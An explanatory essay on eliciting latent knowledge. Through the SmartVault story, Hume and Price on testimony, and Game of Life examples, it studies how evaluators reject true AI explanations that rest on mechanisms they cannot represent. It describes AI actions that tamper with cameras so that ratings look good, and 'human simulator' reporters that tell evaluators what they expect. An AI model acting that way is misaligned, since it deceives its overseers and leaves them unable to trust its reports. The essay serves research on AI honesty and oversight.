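# How people judge AI explanations of unlikely events that their own model of the world cannot represent

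## What the evaluator knows and what the AI knows

People who build and use AI systems often judge an answer by reading it and deciding whether it is right. The person making this judgment is the evaluator, and a favourable verdict is approval. People use approval to check finished answers, and developers also use it as a training signal, adjusting a model to produce more of the answers that evaluators like. Both uses assume that the evaluator can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

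That assumption is weakest where an AI knows more about a situation than the evaluator does. The difficulty is especially awkward when something unlikely happens and its real cause has no place in the evaluator's picture of how the world works. The true explanation then sounds less plausible than a false one built from familiar causes. Researchers study this mostly as part of a broader problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is what the AI's internal computation represents about the world, whether or not its answers reveal it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The report explains the problem through a story about a diamond.

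### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and moving parts that guards a diamond against thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The core of that AI is a predictor, a learned model that predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate predicted pictures. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted picture people would rate highly.

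People can follow some of these action sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the resulting picture. They will give a good rating to a picture of the diamond on its pedestal whether the diamond is really there, the actions have replaced it with a fake, or the actions have tampered with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it has been removed. This can happen without any malice on the AI's part, because the search selects actions that lead to good pictures, including actions that make the picture misleading.

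Yet the AI can foresee that the picture will mislead. To predict correctly what a doctored camera will show once the diamond is gone, the predictor has to account for the doctoring somewhere in its computation. This is why Christiano and colleagues are willing to say that the predictor "knows" about the doctoring. They have no formal definition of knowledge, so they consider only clear cases, where the question is about something plain, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, the answer given is unambiguously false, and the model relies on the truth to get its own predictions right. They set aside ambiguous cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

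### World models and Bayes nets

A world model is the set of things, causes and probabilities that a person or an AI uses to explain and predict what they observe. The post *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a forerunner of the SmartVault report, divides a world model into the possible histories, the probability of each, the possible observations, and a rule that gives the observation each history would produce. Judging a picture means applying that rule in reverse to work out which histories might have produced it.

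A Bayes net is a compact way to write down such a model. Each variable is a node in a diagram, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values its parents (the nodes with arrows pointing to it) can take. Once you have observed some of the variables, you can use the rules of probability to calculate how likely each value of the others is.

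Christiano and colleagues work through a small example in an appendix. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. The system has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The Bayes net for this example has three nodes: "robber stopped", "sensors tampered with" and "diamond looks safe". Arrows run from the first two to the third. The diamond will look safe about 2% of the time, and when it does, anyone who reasons with this net should consider the two causes equally likely.

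The example adds one more fact, X, which is that the action sequence repeatedly accesses a particular location in the computer's memory. In the example this can corrupt neighbouring locations, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The AI's net has an arrow from X to tampering, and when X is present the AI puts the chance of tampering at 49%. The human observers can also see X, but their net has no such arrow, so their figure stays at 1%. If X occurs and the diamond looks safe, the AI considers tampering 49 times as likely as a successful defence, a probability of about 98%, while the observers still consider the two equally likely. Neither side has reasoned incorrectly. The arrow from X to tampering is a missing mechanism, meaning a cause that operates in the world and is in the AI's world model but has no counterpart in the evaluator's.

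As far as anyone knows, real neural networks do not contain a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a real predictor to be a mess of heuristics, correlations and special-purpose models. They argue that a trustworthy training method should work in the tidy case too, and they see no reason why mess would make honesty easier. The simplification does little harm when used to define terms. It would be a poor basis for estimating how often a real model and a real evaluator differ this much, and they offer no such estimate.

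### The direct translator and the human simulator

Developers can try to remedy this by attaching a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a part of the system that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. But developers could end up with either of two quite different reporters.

A direct translator converts the AI's beliefs into the evaluator's terms. The predictor might track what occupies every point in space, while the evaluator thinks in terms of "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and picks the matching phrase. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and gives the answer the evaluator would reach from the only evidence they would have, the video and the list of actions.

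Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Yes | Yes |
| The robber carries off the diamond in plain view | No | No |
| The robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which rips on camera | No | No |
| The robber tampers with the camera, leaves no trace, and takes the diamond | No | Yes |

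People can give reliable answers for every row but the last, so they can build training examples only from those cases. The two reporters give the same answers there, so a score based on those cases cannot distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training on feedback that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when the feedback is perfect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to train models across several levels of oversight, still uses the names of the two reporters to frame the problem.

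### Two meanings of "unlikely"

The memory example is ambiguous in a way that affects everything an evaluator says about rare events. Before anyone knows which actions the AI will take, the AI and the observers agree that tampering has a 1% chance. An AI that reports tampering is then reporting an event that it considers improbable itself, so it needs good evidence by its own standards as well as everyone else's.

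Once X is taken into account, the AI puts the probability of tampering at 49% before the picture arrives, while the evaluator puts it at 1%. After the picture arrives, the AI is almost certain that tampering occurred. Tampering is improbable only under the evaluator's model, so an evaluator who objects that such things hardly ever happen is describing that model and providing no information about memory chips.

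The evaluator cannot easily tell these situations apart in a single case, because a world model usually represents events it cannot explain as chance. The post on world model mismatches gives the example of a person who has no concept of bacteria. When Alice falls ill, this person sees the illness as random, while the AI can trace where the bacteria are and what they do. Christiano and colleagues would not fault an AI for attributing such an event to chance, so long as "chance" covers everything that the human does not model.

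Seeing many cases would help the observers a little. When X is present, the AI expects the diamond to look safe half the time, while the observers expect it 2% of the time. An observer who watched a hundred such cases would see about fifty safe-looking diamonds instead of the expected two, and would realise that X does something. They still would not know whether X protects the diamond or fakes the picture. A single unlikely event would not even suggest to them that X does something.

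### Three reasons for misjudging an answer

An evaluator can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one for various reasons, which call for different remedies. Friedl and colleagues note that a latent fact is always latent for a particular person, and they choose the person asking the questions. The reason a fact is latent for that person varies.

**Missing evidence.** The evaluator has not seen what happened but would understand it. The basic SmartVault story is of this type, since everyone knows that a camera can show a false picture. So is the discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an illustration. Astronomers had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet existed, and roughly where, before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024)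 analyses this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a model on people's ratings, in cases where the raters see only part of what happens. In its mathematical model, the rater has a belief about the full course of events. The rater is unsure which sequence of events took place but includes the true one among the possibilities, whereas an evaluator with a missing mechanism does not. A limitation noted in the paper is that real people in a complex environment form beliefs only about simplified features of what happened.

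Christiano and colleagues recommend installing more sensors, the natural solution here, but don't rely on them because a capable enough system might find a plan that makes them all give misleading readings.

An evaluator may have the evidence and the concepts but lack the time or skill to put them together. Christiano and colleagues imagine that a person could, given long enough, think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the SmartVault's camera. An operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds an attack on number 9. An observer with the same training watches the same footage, thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator explained the attack, the observer could follow every step. The drone in Friedl and colleagues' paper is another example, though they use it to illustrate an AI with a fuller world model. The drone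 sends its laser range readings to both its AI and a human. The human receives every data point and understands what an object's size and distance are, but can't interpret the readings.

An evaluator can have the evidence and reason well but still miss the cause, because their world model does not contain the mechanism. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless, through physical principles that people do not understand. An observer who checked all hundred vulnerabilities would judge this action sequence safe, and so would a reporter that reasoned perfectly within the human Bayes net. An explanation from the AI settled the matter for vulnerability 9, but one would not do so here, because it would rely on physics that the observer has no reason to believe.

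People can acquire missing mechanisms by reading, running experiments and revising their theories, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". They worry that training might give a model a piece of understanding much faster than any human-style inquiry could pass it on. A deeper possible difference is an ontology mismatch, in which the AI and the evaluator use different basic categories to describe the world. For example, an AI might think only in terms of atoms, with nothing in its model corresponding directly to a diamond. A missing mechanism can be a much smaller difference. In the memory example, both nets contain a diamond, a camera and a robber, and they differ by one arrow.

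This distinction determines what we can learn from a given experiment. Human judges lack evidence if a document is hidden from them, and they lack time if they have only ten minutes for a hard problem. In both set-ups, they would recognise the right answer if someone supplied the document or walked them through the solution, so they could come to approve of it. The observer in the memory example has seen the whole action sequence and reasoned correctly from it, but still thinks the odds are even when they are closer to fifty to one. This raises the question of what we can infer from an evaluator's approval of an answer when their world model lacks the mechanism behind it.

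## When a reasonable listener disbelieves a true report

Philosophers considered a simpler version of this question long before AI. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who described Holland to the King of Siam. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water there sometimes became so hard that people walked on it, and that it could hold an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's earlier strange reports because he thought him "a sober fair man," but to this he replied, "now I am sure you lie."

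Locke compares the king with a listener in England. Someone who has lived through English winters will readily believe that a man walked across the ice, because the report agrees with what usually happens. A listener born in the tropics has only the speaker's word for it. If all his own experience contradicts the report, Locke thinks even a witness with a spotless record will hardly persuade him.

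David Hume's essay *Of Miracles* (1748) defends the listener. In a paragraph Hume added to the second edition, an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost, and Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly". Only very strong testimony could have convinced him, because the reports came from a state of nature he knew nothing about. A note explains why the prince could not have worked it out for himself. Water stays liquid until it reaches the freezing point and then hardens all at once, so a prince who had studied cooling water all his life would have expected it only to get colder.

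Hume may be a little generous to the prince here, since a prince who had watched molten metal set had some reason to think ice possible. Still, the case fits the definition of a missing mechanism, because the prince's world model contains water and cold but no causal link from extreme cold to hardness. The case is mild because a winter in Holland would have taught him that link.

### How far a report should move a listener

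Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write E for the event and R for a source's report that E happened:

P(E | R) = P(R | E) × P(E) / [P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | not E) × P(not E)]

P(E) is the probability the listener gave the event before hearing the report. P(R | E) is the probability that the source reports the event if it happened, and P(R | not E) is the probability that the source reports it if it did not happen.

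Suppose the source always reports the event when it happens and falsely reports it 1% of the time when it doesn't. If the event has a one-in-a-million chance under the listener's world model, then by Bayes' rule its probability after the report is about 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.01), or roughly 1 in 10,000. The report raises the listener's probability for the event about a hundredfold, but the listener is still almost certain that it didn't happen.

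A listener who knows the mechanism and starts at 20% ends at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 96%, after hearing the same report. Both listeners heard the same words from an equally reliable source, and both reasoned correctly.

Hume's maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. In this example, the listener should think the event more likely than not only if a false report of it is less likely than the event was to begin with. If the listener puts the odds at a million to one against the event, the source would have to make this false report less than once in a million times. Few sources of any kind would meet that standard, and Hume quotes a Roman proverb about a story too incredible to believe even from Cato.

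Several sources might persuade a listener when one cannot. The minister Richard Price, who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, replied to Hume in his *Four Dissertations* (1767). According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), his basic point was that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. In the example above, each report multiplies the odds by 100, so three independent reports bring a million-to-one listener to even odds and a fourth brings them to 99%. This calculation assumes that the witnesses' errors are unrelated. Four ambassadors who had agreed on a joke would count as one witness, and four copies of the same AI system would also count as roughly one.

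If a listener gives an event zero probability at the start, no number of witnesses can help, because zero times anything is zero. Hume comes close to starting at zero when he says that uniform experience is a "full proof" against a miracle. Price objected that even if a solid had landed on the same face a million times running, it would be only probable, not certain, that it would do so again. Under a rule later named after Laplace, someone who has seen *n* uniform cases and knows nothing else should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next case going the same way. After a million cases, that leaves about one chance in a million for an exception, which is the figure in the example.

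The rule treats all cases as alike, but none of the king's cases were like a Dutch winter. Hume makes this point about the people of Sumatra, who had always seen liquid water in their own climate but had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, and so could not reasonably be sure what would happen to it there. Even a million warm days are very little evidence about a cold one, but a listener can recognize this only by knowing that temperature matters. Listeners who don't know the mechanism can't tell which circumstances make their own experience irrelevant, so they can feel most confident where they have no evidence.

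### Price's lottery

Another of Price's objections shows that improbability alone does not discredit a report. People believe extremely improbable things on slight testimony all the time. If a newspaper that prints the wrong number 1% of the time reports that ticket 79 has won a lottery with a million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though that ticket had only one chance in a million before the report.

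The difference is that a mistaken newspaper could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers. If its mistakes favour no particular number, the chance that it would print 79 when 79 had lost is about 1% divided by a million, or one in a hundred million. Using that figure in Bayes' rule instead of 1% leaves the reader 99% sure of the report, which matches the newspaper's ordinary reliability. The size of the lottery makes no difference. In a letter to Price, Hume called Price's argument "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid", and asked for more time to think about it.

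Price went too far, however, when he concluded that improbability in itself never weakens honest testimony. Laplace, who analysed the lottery in 1814, also analysed a draw from an urn with one white ball and many black ones. Suppose there are 999 black balls and the witness mistakes the colour one time in ten. If she reports white, the chance that the ball was white is only 1 in 112. She can be wrong about a black ball only by calling it white, so all her mistakes about black balls produce the same surprising report.

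The disagreement between Hume and Price therefore depends largely on how false reports are distributed. A report of any one possibility is credible if false reports are spread over many possibilities, but not if they are concentrated on the surprising claim. Hume thought that false reports concentrate on marvels because people enjoy wonder and enjoy passing it on. Laplace noted that the lottery report also loses credibility if the witness has some interest in announcing number 79, such as a bet on it.

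Suppose an AI has learned to say what evaluators expect, so that when it is wrong, it usually gives a familiar cause and names a strange one only once in a thousand times. Its rate of false strange reports is then one in 100,000 instead of one in 100. A listener who knew this, and who thought the event had a one-in-a-million chance, should give the report about a 9% chance of being true. That is still disbelief, but it is some nine hundred times the earlier figure. The overall error rate isn't enough to work this out, because the listener also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the source makes.

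An explanation that names an unfamiliar cause is partly like the lottery and partly like the urn. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the event has *some* cause they have no concept of. If there are a million such causes, all equally likely, each has one chance in five million. If the source's mistakes would be spread evenly over the million, and it doesn't mistake one unfamiliar cause for another, a report naming any one of them should leave the listener about 96% sure, the same as before. If the listener gives the whole group one chance in a million, the answer is again about 1 in 10,000. The answer depends on how much probability the listener had set aside for causes they could not have named, which seems to have been very little for the King of Siam, and not on how odd the named cause sounds.

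### The cost to the source's reputation

The king did not believe in ice, and he also concluded that the ambassador was a liar. Bayes' rule can justify the second conclusion too, even though the ambassador was honest.

So far the listener has known how reliable the source is. Suppose instead that they are 90% sure it has the 1% false-report rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it is worthless, reporting the event half the time whether or not it happens. A reliable source would report the million-to-one event about 1% of the time, nearly always by mistake, and a worthless one would report it half the time. After the listener hears the report, the probability that the source is reliable falls from 90% to (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 15%.

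The table repeats the calculation for listeners who start with different probabilities for the event. They start 90% sure of the source, except in the second column, where they are certain of it.

| Probability of the event before the report | After the report, if certain the source is reliable | After the report, if 90% sure | Confidence in the source afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 62,000 | 15% |
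| 1% | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 96% | 80% | 79% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

Doubt about the source reduces belief most in the second row, where a listener who was certain of the source would end undecided, while one who was fairly sure would dismiss the report. The bottom row shows that a source can gain trust by telling people what they already believe. No row depends on whether the report was true, because the listener can't know that.

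The listener also comes to trust the source less on other subjects. Before the strange report, the source's word would have raised this listener's confidence in a fifty-fifty claim to 94%. Afterwards, it would raise it to only 58%. If the listener could check some of the source's other reports, six correct ones in a row would bring confidence back above 90%, provided a worthless source would be right only half the time on those questions. This requires outcomes to check against, which the ambassador did not have in Siam.

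A source's long record does much more to preserve a listener's trust in the source than to make a strange report believable. If the listener starts 99.99% sure that the source is reliable, the report lowers that only to about 99.5%. The listener still gives the event a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and concludes that a good source has made one of its rare mistakes.

### Do people revise their trust this way?

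Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge sources by the plausibility of what they say. In one of the two formal models they drew on, by the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect tosses a coin. A listener's confidence in the source rises if they already thought its claim more than 50% likely, and falls if they thought it less than 50% likely. For example, someone who is 50% sure that a source is reliable should become only 37.5% sure after it makes a claim they consider 30% likely.

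In the other model, by Olsson and Angere, a source can be less accurate than a coin flip. If you think someone is usually wrong, their saying something is evidence against it. Collins and colleagues call this anti-reliability and give the example of a used-car dealer who recommends one car over another.

In the first experiment, 99 people, recruited largely through email lists at Lund University, rated how convincing six claims were on a scale from 0 to 10, then rated each again after learning who had made it. In one case, Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, claimed either that the best remedy for a severe cough was plenty to drink (expected) or that it was valium (unexpected). Reliable speakers raised the ratings by an average of 1.84 points, and unreliable speakers lowered them by 0.72. The drop fits the idea of anti-reliability, since a merely uninformative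 speaker would have left the ratings unchanged.

In a companion experiment that reversed the order, 131 people rated the speaker's reliability, read what the speaker had said, and then rated the speaker again. Expected claims raised the rating by 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by 1.12 points (95% interval 0.8 to 1.43). This suggests that people, like the king, trust a speaker less after hearing an unexpected claim, though they react less drastically than he did.

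The replication was less clear. Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 79 people in each. The effect of the speaker on the claim was stronger this time, at +2.23 for reliable speakers and −1.73 for unreliable ones. Expected claims again improved the speaker's rating, by 0.51. But unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.2, with an interval from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22. It is therefore unclear whether the rating fell at all, and that fall is the part of the theory that matters most here.

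In a third experiment, which avoided asking about reliability, 416 participants read about a speaker, such as Michael, telling someone else something expected or unexpected. The speaker then told the participants something on which they had no strong opinion, for example that a medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated only this second claim. A control group read the second claim alone. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.05. Compared with the control group, an unexpected first claim lowered ratings by 0.56, but this fell just short of the researchers' criterion for a clear effect. What a speaker says on one subject therefore seems to affect how people judge the speaker's next claim, although it is less certain that surprise lowers their ratings.

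These surprises were small. Before they knew who was speaking, participants rated the unexpected claims 2.96 out of 10 on average in the Lund sample and 4.31 in the first Mechanical Turk sample, far from one chance in a million. The milder surprise in that Mechanical Turk sample might explain the weaker effect there, but the experiments did not test that. The unexpected claims also did not require concepts that the participants lacked. The speakers were imaginary people, so the study did not test how people read explanations of an AI's decisions. The study supports the general direction of the calculation, but it can't show whether anyone's trust really falls from 90% to 15%.

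Collins and colleagues point out that participants had no proof that the unexpected claims were false. They judged the speaker by how accurate they expected the speaker to be, not by an actual record of accuracy. People can do this far more often than they can prove someone wrong. The researchers see this as a possible cause of political polarisation, because people who trust someone less for holding a surprising view will then discount the next thing that person says. If they go further and treat the person as anti-reliable, taking each claim as evidence that the claim is false, even a true statement will push them away from the truth.

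### Defending the distrust

There is a good case for the king's disbelief. Hume argues that the many forged miracles and prophecies exposed over the centuries ought to make us suspicious of the next one. He also gives an example from country places and provincial towns, where two young people of similar standing need only see each other twice before the neighbours start saying they will marry. Sensible listeners know how much people enjoy spreading such news, so they wait for better evidence.

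This sort of caution can look excellent when judged by how often it is right. Suppose an event happens on one occasion in a million, and a source reports it every time it happens but also on 1% of the occasions when it doesn't. Over a hundred million occasions, the source will make 100 true reports and about a million false ones. A listener who rejects them all will be right about 10,000 times for each time they are wrong.

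This defence fails if the listener's estimate of one in a million comes from a model that lacks a mechanism for the event. Suppose the event actually happens one time in five in the situations where the AI speaks up. Out of a hundred such occasions, the AI makes 20 true reports and fewer than one false one. A listener who rejects them all is wrong about 96% of the time, using the same policy that was right 99.99% of the time in the earlier case. The mistakes are also concentrated in exactly those cases where the AI knows something the listener doesn't.

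Rejecting the claimed cause of an event can also lead people to reject sound evidence about what happened. Hume tells of a physician, De Sylva, whom the authorities in Paris sent to examine a Mademoiselle Thibaut after her supposedly miraculous cure. Witnesses had testified that she had been gravely ill. De Sylva found her well and declared that she could not have been so ill, because nobody could have recovered so completely so quickly. Hume approves of this reasoning, and he may well be right about miracles. But a doctor who had never heard of an effective new drug could reason the same way about a patient it had cured, and would reject an accurate medical history.

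The observers of the SmartVault face a milder version of this problem. They already consider tampering as likely as not, so they are not hard to persuade. If an AI that they are 90% sure of reports only that someone or something has tampered with the camera, they should become 94% sure of the tampering. Suppose the AI also names the memory corruption as the cause, which the observers consider a one-in-a-million possibility. They will probably conclude that the AI is mistaken or worthless. If they also think that a mistaken AI would be as likely to tell this story when the camera was sound as when something else had interfered with it, the report should leave them almost exactly at even odds, even though they would have believed the AI about the tampering if it had left out the cause.

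## What a true answer says once put in the evaluator's terms

An AI can get around this disbelief by leaving out unfamiliar causes and describing events only in terms the evaluator already has. In 2021, Christiano formally described how an AI could do this. His setup makes it possible to say exactly what this translation keeps and loses.

### Two maps between world models

Christiano writes the human's world model as W = (S, P, Ω, O), where S is the set of possible histories, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, and O maps each history to the observation it would produce. The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Both models have the same Ω because the human and the AI watch the same video, but everything else can differ. For example, a history in S might include the position of each tree in a garden, while a history in S′ might describe the plants using categories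 that don't include trees.

Questions in ordinary language get their meaning from the human's model. A function called Answer takes a question, together with probabilities over the histories in S, and gives the reply. Christiano uses it to define two ways of answering a question q after seeing an observation ω:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

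Both formulas are easiest to read from the inside out. For the intended answer, the AI works out which of its own histories could have produced the video and how probable each one is. The map c then turns each of those histories into the human history that describes the same events, perhaps by grouping small parts into whole objects or by sorting plants into trees and shrubs. HumanAnswer goes directly from the video to the human histories that could have produced it, without using c.

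An AI with a much better model of its own can still end up giving the human answer. It can take one of its own histories, s′, work out what video s′ would produce, and then ask what a human would infer from that video. Christiano calls this indirect map c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The direct translator uses the map c, and the human simulator uses c*. Suppose someone has hacked a camera so that it shows a cat in an empty room. Given the AI's history of the hacked camera, c returns the human's history of a hacked camera, while c* returns a history with a cat, because that is what the video suggests.

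The maps also respond differently to small changes. In some histories close to the one with the perfect hack, the hack goes slightly wrong and a glitch shows on screen. The map c classifies all of these histories, including the perfect hack, as hacks, but c* classifies the perfect hack as a cat and the ones with a glitch as hacks, so its answer jumps although almost nothing in the room has changed. Christiano hoped to use this jump to tell the maps apart but couldn't find a way to make it work. He would need to know which changes inside the AI's model correspond to, say, turning the camera a little to the left, and the easy way to learn that is to go through the video again.

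### What the intended map leaves out

Even the map c loses information. Alice's illness looks random to someone with no concept of bacteria. The map keeps the fact that she is sick but drops the bacteria, so two AI histories that differ only in their bacteria become the same human history. If Bob will catch the illness tomorrow in one but not the other, the human's model cannot distinguish them, and his falling ill looks like bad luck to the human.

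The loss is greater if the human has no concept of sickness either. Alice's cough is then noise too, and the human's model will be very bad at predicting what happens to her. Sometimes it isn't clear what c should do. If Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill, c has to round her condition to "sick" or "not sick", and neither is quite right. Christiano thought it would be better for an AI to describe the complication than to round it off, though he did not think safety required this.

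A missing mechanism is the kind of thing c drops. The statements that remain can all be true, but the AI's reason for expecting the events they describe may have no counterpart in S.

### A hidden emitter in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues work through the maps in John Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to program. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The AI knows these rules and reasons about individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large squares of the grid, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects.

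| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
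| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves straight | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all categories for anything confusing. The other objects correspond to exact patterns of cells, so c is straightforward for them. To find the probability of a D at some place and time, the direct translator checks each of the AI's histories for the D's five-cell pattern there and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it.

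Suppose the grid also contains a pattern that emits a D every 30 steps, and that people can see the objects themselves instead of only the cell counts. The pattern is added here as an illustration and isn't in Christiano and colleagues' example. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier note that came out of a week's work with Christiano, has a similar case. Players of the game call a D a glider and a pattern that keeps producing them a glider gun. The people in the note have never heard of glider guns and class them as "soup", roughly the same category as Active.

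The hidden pattern doesn't match any of the exact objects, so c files it under Active too. Over 300 steps it emits a D on steps 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 300, and on no others. In people's model, each of the ten emissions had a 2% chance of happening, and each of the other 290 steps had a 98% chance of passing without one:

0.02¹⁰ × 0.98²⁹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰

That is about 3 chances in 10²⁰. An AI that has identified the pattern and can see that nothing is blocking it considers the same ten emissions almost certain.

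The tiny probability alone is no reason to doubt the account. Any other list of ten steps out of the 300 would have been just as improbable, like any single ticket in Price's lottery, and in people's model the chance of getting ten emissions, whenever they occur, is 4%. The low probability becomes a problem when a familiar explanation competes with the true one. Suppose the Active region lies at the edge of what people can see, and they assign a total probability of one in a billion to the region emitting nothing while ten Ds, 30 steps apart, happened to travel in from outside. This explanation is false, but in their model it is about 30 billion times as probable as the true one.

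If someone asks where the Ds came from, the direct translator will answer that the Active region emitted them, while the human simulator will say they almost certainly came from outside. The direct translator's answer is true and contains no unfamiliar words, but people would still reject it because their model cannot represent the one fact that would have made it believable.

### "By chance" and "something beyond your ken"

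People might also ask why the Ds came out every 30 steps. In their model, Active regions emit Ds at random, so the best translation of the AI's knowledge may be that it happened by chance, where "chance" covers everything people don't model. The AI could instead say that something beyond their understanding caused it, if their model allows for such a cause.

Christiano and colleagues think the choice between these wordings doesn't matter much, but it does in the emitter example, because people will use the answer to decide what to expect. If they take "by chance" literally, they will put the probability of another D on step 330 at 2%, when the AI considers it almost certain. Telling them that an unknown cause is at work would at least warn them that the 2% figure may not apply.

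Whether either answer is acceptable depends on what explanation people already had. Christiano and colleagues imagine that Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field around a neuron. An AI that attributes his answer to randomness has done nothing wrong, because nobody expected a further explanation, and people know just as little about the ordinary chemistry of neurons.

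Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People do have an explanation for this: Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. They don't know how memory works, but their explanation still refers to something real in his brain. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and triggers the neurons that make him say it, it is false to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. "Something beyond your ken made him say it" would be an acceptable answer. If Bob's memory were working normally, "by chance" would be false, since his answer would have the cause people already attribute to it.

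The same distinction applies to a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. An AI might represent the chair as constantly changing fields, but it should still agree that the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped the chair for a lookalike, it would be false to say that nothing had happened to it, even if nobody understood how the swap was done. It would also be false if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. People could then argue about whether it was still the same chair, but they could not truthfully say that it had just been standing there.

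The case of miasma is harder because the evaluator's concept is itself mistaken. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people it answers to blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is people's only explanation for why guests at the same party fall ill together, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present. The illnesses have a common cause, which people call "miasma", so calling them a coincidence would be further from the truth. But if a terrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not call that miasma, however similar the result looks.

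Christiano and colleagues do not rely much on this case, because the idea of miasma is too vague to settle what counts as a correct answer. The case also shows how little a good translation may achieve, since people who hear that miasma was present might get rid of the bad smells but go on shaking hands.

Their last example is a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch and puts on a plate. They don't require a correct answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" because which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry is a matter of definition. They do expect a truthful answer about why it looks like one. If the AI assembled it by a process that people could not follow, it can say that the atoms came together by chance or that something happened that people can't understand, but not that someone picked the strawberry from a plant. If it claims that, people can ask where the plant came from,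 then where its seed came from, until they get back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual.

An AI can acceptably attribute an event to chance or to something unknown when people had no explanation to begin with, or when something they don't understand has replaced the usual cause. That answer is false when the usual cause was at work. Wrongly naming the usual cause does the most harm, and it is also the answer that sounds best.

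### Telling the usual cause from another one

To apply this, someone has to define "the usual cause" precisely enough to search for it inside a model. The Alignment Research Center tried to do this for gliders in its 2022 *Finding gliders in the game of life*, which describes scientists who have only two sensors, A and B, each reporting whether one cell is alive. Sensor B fires 100 steps after sensor A about a hundred times as often as it would by chance. The scientists suppose that an object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that it consists of five live cells.

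The scientists also have a trained model that predicts the sensor readings. ARC proposes to search this model for the reason the pattern is so common, which is that five cells sometimes form a glider and nothing then gets in its way. In a new case, the scientists can check whether those two things happened and, if not, treat the case as possibly something other than a glider. Nobody has to understand the alternative, so this would be a mechanical way to get the answer "not for the usual reason".

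A glider gun also causes a difficulty here. Its gliders are real, but the explanation that covers the usual ones includes the fact that they form at random when the grid starts up, so the method would mark the gun's gliders as anomalies. ARC considers that judgment fair, but the scientists wanted to know whether a glider went past, and one did. The method would also mark a machine built to fool the sensors as an anomaly.

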